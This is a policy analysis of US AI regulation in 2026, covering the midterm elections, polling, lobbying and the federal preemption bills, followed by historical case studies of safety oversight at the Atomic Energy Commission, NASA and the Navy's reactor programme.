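*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. By contrast, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' opposition to AI data centres helped shape key races.

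Some evidence supports the stronger view. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

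But someone who always votes Democratic could truthfully call an issue a major factor even though it didn't change their vote. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for reasons such as electricity bills that have little to do with catastrophic risk. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that AI was connected to other issues that did decide votes, including the economy and corruption. That seems the most plausible reading, but it is only moderately encouraging for frontier safety rules, because a new member of Congress who won on electricity prices has a mandate to restrict data centres but little mandate to require outside audits.

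Politicians may still act on their own reading of the result. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's campaign groups less than before.

### What polls on AI rules measure

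Americans usually support AI regulation when pollsters ask about it in general terms. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults, 80 percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. The question combined AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and the only drawback of rules it mentioned was slower development.

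Support for a particular bill depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. The encyclopedia entry on SB 1047 lists several polls of Californians from the summer of 2024. In three of them, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Between 59 and 70 percent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state agency and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups. In that poll, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

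The Chamber's description was more misleading, because the bill exempted nearly all small start-ups. The institute's question was also slanted, in the bill's favor, because it left out the possible effect on open models. The gap of at least 31 points in support suggests that most people had no settled opinion about SB 1047. Public support for "AI safety" may do little to protect a specific rule once its opponents start advertising, unless people already know what the rule does.

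### Why spending and results are hard to connect

Companies lobby most when a rule threatens them, so comparing the passage rates of bills they fight and bills they ignore is misleading. Suppose they fight only the strict bills that have a real chance of passing. Half of those bills would pass without lobbying, and 30 percent pass with it. Of the bills they ignore, 5 percent pass. The lobbied bills would be six times as likely to become law as the ignored ones, even though lobbying had stopped two in every five that would otherwise have passed.

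Total lobbying spending reveals very little about how hard large technology companies pushed for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Minkin, of the campaign group Issue One, calculated that eight of them spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, while Congress was considering the moratorium. It then lost 99–1 in the Senate. The same companies spent about $35 million in the second half, so most of their lobbying budget probably pays for a permanent operation that works on whatever is before Congress.

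The money also can't be divided cleanly between "industry" and "safety", because an AI company may support some safety rules and oppose others. Anthropic lobbies for some rules and against parts of others, as it did with SB 1047. In the second quarter of 2026, its lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but backed the Illinois audit law, while its president funded a group that wants to override state laws. A total for "AI industry lobbying" therefore combines money spent for different purposes.

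For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems governments discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about companies' influence over academic research, which, like agenda-setting, does not appear in lobbying reports. These were the experts' judgements, and the study did not test whether a particular law would have been different without the companies. The AI Now Institute describes one possible case of agenda-setting, in which companies that had called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 later presented regulation as a barrier to innovation.

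The most useful quantitative work predates modern AI policy. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak relationship between a side's resources and whether it won. Defenders of existing policy usually succeeded. One explanation is that existing policy already reflects past lobbying, so money may matter more than the weak relationship suggests.

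That finding fits the AI record fairly well. The opponents of SB 1047 won in 2024 while defending the status quo, since California had no frontier law. In 2025 the supporters of a moratorium had to change the law to cancel state rules, and they lost despite being much richer than most of their opponents. A safety rule may therefore be easier to defend than it was to pass. But the companies' clearest successes were smaller changes to the drafts of SB 1047 and the EU code of practice, which the spending totals don't capture.

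## Federal bills that trade state powers for national rules, 2026

The 2025 moratorium failed partly because it would have barred state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. In 2026, members of both parties in Congress drafted federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for preempting state laws. Their main bill goes further than the laws of California, New York and Illinois in several ways. How much power the states would lose under it depends on a few words that changed between drafts.

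### From the March framework to the Fable 5 restriction

The White House sent Congress its own proposal on 20 March, as Trump's December order had required. The proposal was for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" the same day. The December order's list of state laws to spare from preemption did not include frontier safety laws. A light standard makes sense if the main danger is that fifty state legislatures will slow down a useful technology.

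That position became harder to hold in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with what Bullock calls unprecedented cyber capabilities. Administration officials, who had spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security, began to speak of balancing innovation with safety. They even considered requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a preemption bill, and Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos's capabilities had led her to join him.

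In early June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models for offensive cyber capabilities. According to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days of access to a model before release.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory restriction on Anthropic. It used export controls, which normally limit what companies may sell abroad, to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. It released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

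Bullock objects that officials seemed to have been caught by surprise, relied on powers that nobody had designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. He leaves open whether the decision itself was wise, because people disagreed about how serious the underlying vulnerability was. The episode weakened the argument that the federal government only needed to remove state rules, because it had just stopped a model itself. It also gave developers a reason to want a federal statute, which can limit officials as well as companies.

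### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, eight days before the Fable 5 restriction. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire an independent verification organisation, an outside body that assesses whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft would set fines of up to $1 million a day and provide $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would license the verification organisations.

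In exchange, states could not for three years enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce general laws and rules on what happens after a model is deployed. CAISI, the federal regulator, would also lose its authority after three years, so if Congress did not renew the act, regulation of AI development would return to the states.

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no directly applicable precedent. Bullock considers the phrase narrower than "relating to" but broader than the anti-spam law's "expressly regulates". He expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it says, as they have with comparable clauses on energy, air pollution, meat and trucking.

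On that reading, the draft would override state laws well beyond frontier safety. Bullock thinks these would almost certainly include Colorado's rewritten AI law and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about state chatbot laws. They regulate companies that offer chatbots, but some of those companies might have to retrain the model to comply, and retraining counts as development. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same problem, though it expects laws about how companies present chatbots to the public to be easier to save from preemption.

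Trahan's office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized", a word with no separate legal meaning in the draft, and said state attorneys general would still enforce the standards. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states still objected, and Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes their complaint that the draft overrode state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The complaint is right about copyright, privacy and discrimination, where the draft would have displaced state rules on development and put little in their place, but wrong about frontier safety, where the federal duties were stronger.

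The draft also had critics on the right and in the industry. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked much of the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan. It drops the draft's sections on schools and jobs and sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the upper two tiers must also meet the duties of the tier below.

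| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register with the government; report on risks from internal use |
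| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether precautions are adequate |

The spending test narrows a gap in the state laws. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue and a $2 billion training budget is exempt from most of California's duties but would fall into the bill's large tier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the test for covering such companies. The large tier still excludes a laboratory that sells nothing, because a developer has to pass the revenue test too. The bill's incident reporting rules also improve on the state laws, since the theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

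The verifier's standard is more lenient than it sounds, because it treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings its users $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. The model would pass easily. Now suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk, saving $500 million in expected losses. A court applying SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would probably expect the company to buy the safeguard, but the federal test, read literally, would not require it.

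Bullock criticised the June draft because it was unclear what would happen when auditors found a company's precautions inadequate. The July bill only partly fixes this. The company has 14 days to tell its verifier what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A company that skips these steps can be fined $1 million a day, but the bill sets no express penalty for a company that responds but changes nothing. Trahan's November revision adds corrective orders, which would close this gap if they can compel a company to act before the danger becomes imminent.

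The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No state law includes this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

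These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is clearly a response to improvisation like that seen in June, but it might not have prevented the Fable 5 restriction, because it depends on the government's reason for acting. If the Commerce Department said it was worried about espionage, or about damage below the catastrophic threshold, it could argue that its export powers were unaffected, which would leave the President with more freedom to respond to a smaller danger than to a larger one.

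### Two state laws under each text

The preemption clause in the July bill is narrower than the one in June. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan revised the approach and called for floor preemption, under which the federal rules would override only weaker state laws.

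On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

California's SB 53 and a hypothetical state law passed in 2027 show how much the wording matters. The hypothetical law would bar any developer from releasing a frontier model until an outside body approves it.

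| Text | SB 53 | Imagined approval law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House framework, March | Would probably fall, if Congress followed the advice | Would probably fall |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Mostly falls, for three years | Falls, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Mostly falls, with no end date; whistleblower protection probably stands | Falls, with no end date |
| Trahan's revision, November | Weaker parts fall; stronger parts may stand | Probably stands |
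| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Depends on the eventual bill's wording | Depends on the eventual bill's wording |

The June draft would have stopped the approval law because its definition of "development" included deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds. A state might try to get around this by forbidding local businesses to buy unapproved models. That might work if courts looked only at the law's wording, since the law would regulate buyers. Bullock expects courts to look at how the law functions, in which case it would fail as California's pork ban did, because it would in effect require developers to get approval.

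SB 53 would have fared little better, because the frameworks it requires mostly describe what a company does before release. But California could have argued that incident reports on released models concerned "post-deployment activities", which the draft protected.

The July bill would clearly preempt the approval law, because its clause on auditing expressly covers any requirement to obtain approval as a condition of release. Its effect on SB 53 is slightly less clear, because the bill doesn't define "new". California could argue that a law in force since January 2026 isn't new, or that a duty already in the federal act isn't. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, and a judge would probably follow it, since the clause would otherwise have little effect on the laws it was written for. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive, because it covers disclosure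 by employees, while the federal clause covers disclosure by developers. That protection would matter because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

As written, the July bill would bar states from copying the mild parts of SB 1047 but seems to leave them free to try its core and most contested part, a duty to take reasonable care. The duty is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reports, so a state that passed one in 2027 would seem to be outside all three areas. This isn't certain, because a developer could still argue that the duty conflicted with the federal balance of risks and benefits.

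The clause is also broader than its supporters suggest because the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, while the ban on state rules covers any AI developer. If someone built a dangerous model with less computing power, federal law would not require a framework and states could not require one. A court might narrow the ban because the section's headings say "frontier". Federal officials could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

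The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to build. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California would lose most of SB 53 that day, but the first federal safety frameworks wouldn't be due until 1 March 2028. The largest developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take clients. A simple amendment could keep state duties in force until the matching federal ones began.

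### The case for a national rule

The strongest argument for federal action is capacity. Bullock reasons that AI may have very serious security consequences within ten years, perhaps within two, and that only the federal government could manage them, because it has far more staff, money and expertise than any state. It can't build a competent regulator in a few months once a crisis has started, so Bullock argues that it should start building one now.

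Illinois and the FRONTIER Act treat auditors differently. In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be unsafe. The government could also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would give officials a basis they now lack for objecting to one as thin as xAI's.

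The federal government also has knowledge that states lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on biological and nuclear weapons. A state auditor could hardly test whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, because the information needed to judge the answer is secret.

All this supports having federal rules, but it is a much weaker reason to ban state ones, since a federal agency can become competent while California's law stays in force. The practical case for some preemption is that good evaluators are scarce and should not examine the same company three times against three standards. The political case is that Obernolte would not have agreed to the duties without it. His office presents a uniform standard as one of the bill's main purposes. Bullock, who opposed the June draft, thought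 it would be "a very reasonable compromise" to trade state rules on transparency, audits and incidents for federal rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes close to that trade. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the broader version.

The capacity argument also depends on the government using its capacity. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The July bill would put his department in charge of the verifiers, the minimum requirements and the emergency orders. It also drops the June draft's $100 million a year, and its registration fees cover only the cost of registration. State attorneys general could sue for fines themselves, which offers some protection against a passive administration. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation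 would pause their cases, so an administration that wanted to be lenient with a company could sue first and proceed slowly.

### Would a ceiling freeze the standards of 2026?

Bullock worries less about losing the existing state laws than about losing the ones that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. California, New York and Illinois meant their laws as foundations. As models become more dangerous, he expects legislatures to adopt rules that were politically impossible in 2026. States have found it much easier to pass AI laws than Congress has, so a federal act that blocked further state laws might stay the only one for a long time, however inadequate it became. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling".

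Regulations can change faster than statutes, which is the best reply to the fear that companies in 2030 will still be running the tests of 2026. Federal officials would have to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the July bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, so that tests can improve along with the models.

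Annual reviews could make a safety framework more demanding, but they could not add powers that Congress never authorised, such as requiring approval before release. On this point the July bill is worse than the June draft, because it drops the three-year limit on the ban, although it covers fewer subjects. Merrill's observation about important statutes that nobody can amend suggests that a permanent ban could outlast the reasons for it. A ban that expired would at least force Congress to revisit the subject.

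Companies have an interest in settling federal rules early. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation later and might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Such a bill is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the Illinois audits, though a company can sincerely want a safety law and still prefer to draft it.

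### Who decides which law is "more protective"?

Floor preemption would remove most of the danger that rules freeze, because states could keep adding to the federal rule. But safety laws are harder to rank than minimum wages, which differ by a single number. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours, but only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. If a judge compared the two laws as wholes, California might lose its whistleblower protection because its reporting deadline was too long. Comparing them provision by provision would avoid that.

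Even single provisions can be hard to compare. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the federal bill allows fines of $1 million a day. If New York treats a continuing failure as one violation, its maximum penalty is higher for a one-day failure but lower for a ten-day one.

The hypothetical approval law looks more protective than a federal act with no approval requirement, but a developer could dispute this, sometimes correctly. If its new model was good at finding flaws in hospital software, for example, the developer would argue that waiting three months for approval left patients exposed to hackers for longer.

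At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast listed who would decide as an unsettled question. If the Commerce Department decides, an official serving a President who has spent a year attacking state AI laws could rule that the strictest of them are not really protective. Judges would be more independent but slower, and developers could challenge each new state rule. A state law that applies until a court finds it weaker is far more useful than one the state must defend before using it. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise of 2025 failed over a similar problem, because nobody could say how much burden on AI was "undue".

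### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

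That majority makes a floor more likely to pass the House than a ceiling. But most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has asked for a single national standard since 2025. A floor would let California and New York keep setting stricter standards, which his December order was meant to stop.

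Democrats can wait on preemption, because the state laws remain in force if nothing passes. But waiting also means going without the federal verifiers and emergency powers, which leaves the government to handle the next Fable 5 with whatever authority it can find. Trump also has reason to hesitate, even over the July version. It would give him most of the preemption he wants for frontier safety, but it would limit his power to restrict a model the way his administration did in June.

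## Safety rules inside single government projects, 1946 to 2003

If competition makes organisations cut back on safety, a government project with no domestic rival should find its own safety rules easier to keep. Three American programmes allow a rough test. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) oversaw nuclear power until 1975, NASA flew the country's only crewed spacecraft, and a small Navy office has controlled the reactors on American warships since 1948. The AEC and NASA both compromised on safety under pressure, although neither had a domestic rival.

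### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave the government a near monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from the hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties and the AEC's weapons work proved incompatible in a single agency. AEC officials were more confident that safety questions would be settled in time than that companies would build reactors without encouragement.

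The AEC also felt pressure to hurry. One commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and members of Congress threatened to have the government build reactors itself if private industry was too slow.

An early test came in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers said there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. While the application was still open, the AEC's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved a conditional permit three to one, and the AEC refused to show Michigan's governor the advisers' report.

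Congress responded in 1957 by making such reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. Congressional staff also considered splitting the AEC in two, but advised against it because a separate regulator would struggle to find qualified people. The breeder was eventually built. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and part of its fuel melted, but no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

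### The emergency cooling dispute

By 1966 reactors had grown so large that the AEC's experts could no longer be sure the containment building would hold if the core melted. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a working reactor. It was supposed to flood the core with water after a pipe broke.

According to *Containing the Atom*, by J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Milton Shaw was responsible for developing the breeder and also controlled the safety research budget as head of the AEC's reactor development division. When the White House budget office refused the increases the AEC wanted, Shaw spent a growing share of the money on the breeder's safety questions. Spending on the safety of existing reactor types fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The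 commissioners supported Shaw, and the contractor in Idaho laid off researchers.

In late 1970 the Idaho team ran four small tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. Manufacturers said the metal around the fuel would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that it became brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950.

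The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results from the public, and at first from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Stephen Hanauer, who was leading a review for the AEC's regulators, learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the main cooling project would lose their jobs without more funding. The Idaho team had already taken the test model apart to build a better one, and had no money to reassemble it.

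The Washington Post broke the story in May 1971. Within a month the AEC issued temporary cooling standards, before Hanauer's group had finished its work. Oak Ridge scientists privately warned that the new limit of 2,300 degrees might not keep the metal from becoming brittle. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 took 135 days, exposed the disagreements among the AEC's own experts, and led to what Walker and Wellock call small but important changes to the standards.

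The AEC's technical position was better than its conduct. The Idaho model had one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so water could escape from the model more easily. Later research resolved the main questions. The temporary standards also forced some plants to run at lower power, which the industry opposed.

The AEC's double role explains only part of the delay. The first contractor also managed the work badly, and Shaw insisted on building the test reactor to very high standards. But the AEC let its contractor lay off the people who had just found that the cooling might not work, and an agency mainly interested in whether it worked would be very unlikely to do that.

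### What the 1974 split changed

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving its regulatory work to the NRC and its research and development to another new agency. Both opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One critic had compared letting the AEC regulate what it promoted to letting a fox guard a henhouse. But President Nixon had asked for a new agency during the oil crisis because he wanted faster licensing. The split therefore appealed both to people who thought the AEC was too lax and to those who thought it was too slow.

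After the split, officials in charge of promoting reactors could no longer overrule the regulators, but that did not guarantee good regulation. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading what was happening, cut back the emergency cooling. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson.

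A separate regulator is still exposed to politics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations, and in June he became the first president to dismiss one of its commissioners, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the recent reforms have made the agency more efficient, but warn that further changes could undermine its independence.

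### NASA before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the failure to the joint's original design. NASA's engineers had called the design unacceptable. As damage to the seals got worse from flight to flight, managers played it down in briefings and came to treat it as a normal risk.

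In July 1985, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of damage to the booster seals. The constraint could have stopped Challenger's last launch, but he waived it for that flight and for every earlier flight after he imposed it. The senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch did not know the constraint existed.

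On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. Marshall managers challenged them on a conference call, and Thiokol's executives overruled their own staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The Rogers Commission was surprised that, in many hours of testimony, no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff. At two NASA centres, the safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

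The commission also described relentless pressure to fly more often. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. It had no American rival, though Europe's Ariane rocket was competing for some of the commercial business. But NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights, and had taken on military and commercial customers who expected their satellites to go up on time. It could meet these commitments only by flying more often.

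Historians disagree about how much to blame individual managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission blamed managers there and at Thiokol for a danger they knew about or should have noticed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged seals, the damage looked more acceptable. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have solved the problem.

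### Why the reforms had faded by 2003

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that had direct authority throughout NASA and was independent of the programmes it checked. NASA set up a new safety office that year. President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which eased some of the pressure to launch. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew.

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, and seven more astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

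The shuttle's original specifications required a design that would not shed debris. Yet foam came off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and NASA came to see it as a maintenance problem. After Columbia's launch, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing in orbit. They failed partly because managers wanted proof that the images were needed, which the engineers could hardly give without seeing the wing.

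Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but they rarely challenged what they heard. The main reason is probably that NASA had carried out only part of the 1986 recommendation, which left safety engineers reliant for their jobs on the people they would have had to challenge. The board found that the new office never got direct authority, and that safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes and centres for funding.

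Other changes made this weakness worse. NASA cut shuttle staff during the 1990s and gave more of the work to a contractor. The long run of successful flights made the remaining precautions look excessive. NASA had also promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

According to Spaceflight Now's summary, the board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's requirements and any waivers. In 1986 the reformers had focused on giving safety staff a stronger voice, but the 2003 proposal would have taken the power to waive rules from the managers who had to meet the launch date. The board's main model was the Navy.

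### The naval reactor programme

Admiral Hyman Rickover set up Naval Reactors, the Navy's reactor programme, in 1948. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so his programme belonged partly to the agency that handled the cooling dispute badly.

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan put the programme's arrangements into Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). The order puts one director in charge of the programme in both the Navy and the Energy Department, which had inherited this part of the AEC's work. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and the President must approve the appointment. The term is eight years, but the secretaries of the two departments can end it early if they agree.

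In 1984 Congress provided that this executive order would stay in force "until changed by law", according to the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*. Executive orders are usually weak protection because the next president can revoke them, but no president can now revoke this one alone. Congress kept the wording when it moved the provision to another part of the code in December 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*.

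Naval Reactors sets the technical requirements for designing, building and running the reactors, and it trains and examines the crews. A ship's captain can't waive those requirements to leave port on time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also praised the programme for encouraging dissent. When nobody objects to a proposal, the programme's managers are expected to look for objections themselves. By 2003 the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, and senior NASA managers had attended the 143rd session of the course.

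By then Naval Reactors had also accumulated more than 5,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show that accidents are nearly impossible. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,700 chance of an accident every year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of no accidents in 5,000 reactor-years.

The record also leaves out the nuclear submarine Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, because the Navy does not count the sinking as a reactor accident. But the reactor probably shut down after a leak elsewhere in the boat, leaving the crew without the power they needed to reach the surface. Rickover's programme later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

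Outsiders can check only part of this record. Civilian operators need an NRC licence (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025, *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*), but the Navy's warships don't. The NRC has reviewed naval reactor designs only as an adviser, and much of the technical information is classified. The Navy would struggle to hide a large release of radiation in a harbour, but it could keep a near miss secret for decades. The AEC's failures became public through leaks, hearings and angry members of Congress, so the two programmes' records may differ partly because outsiders could see more of the AEC's.

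The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's praise was not entirely independent either. Its executive secretary had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and five members of its analysis and support team had naval reactor backgrounds. They knew the programme well but were also likely to think highly of it. Admiral Frank Bowman, the programme's director, was more careful. He said in House testimony published by NR-HA that he was not qualified to judge what had caused the Columbia accident or to tell NASA what to change.

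### What made the Navy different?

Long tenure and technical skill can't be the whole explanation. The cooling dispute happened under Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who chaired the AEC for ten years, longer than a naval director's standard term. Shaw had worked for Rickover and brought the Navy's strict standards to the AEC, where they helped delay the safety tests. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* describes how Idaho scientists resented having to build a short-lived test reactor to standards meant to protect a submarine crew.

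Separating promotion from regulation doesn't explain Naval Reactors' safety record either, because the office both develops the reactors and decides whether they are safe. Rickover also lobbied Congress hard for more nuclear ships. Congress kept this arrangement when it split the AEC. The conflict of interest that damaged the AEC is a danger, but it doesn't always lead to bad decisions.

The most plausible difference is who had the power to refuse and what they risked by refusing. A Naval Reactors director who holds back a reactor delays fleet plans that other officers are responsible for. At NASA, the managers who granted waivers also had to keep the shuttle on schedule, and they controlled the safety staff's budget. At the AEC, the regulators depended on evidence from Shaw's division, whose main task was to build the breeder. Naval Reactors also had an unusually direct reason for caution,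 because sailors sleep close to its reactors and foreign ports can turn its ships away.

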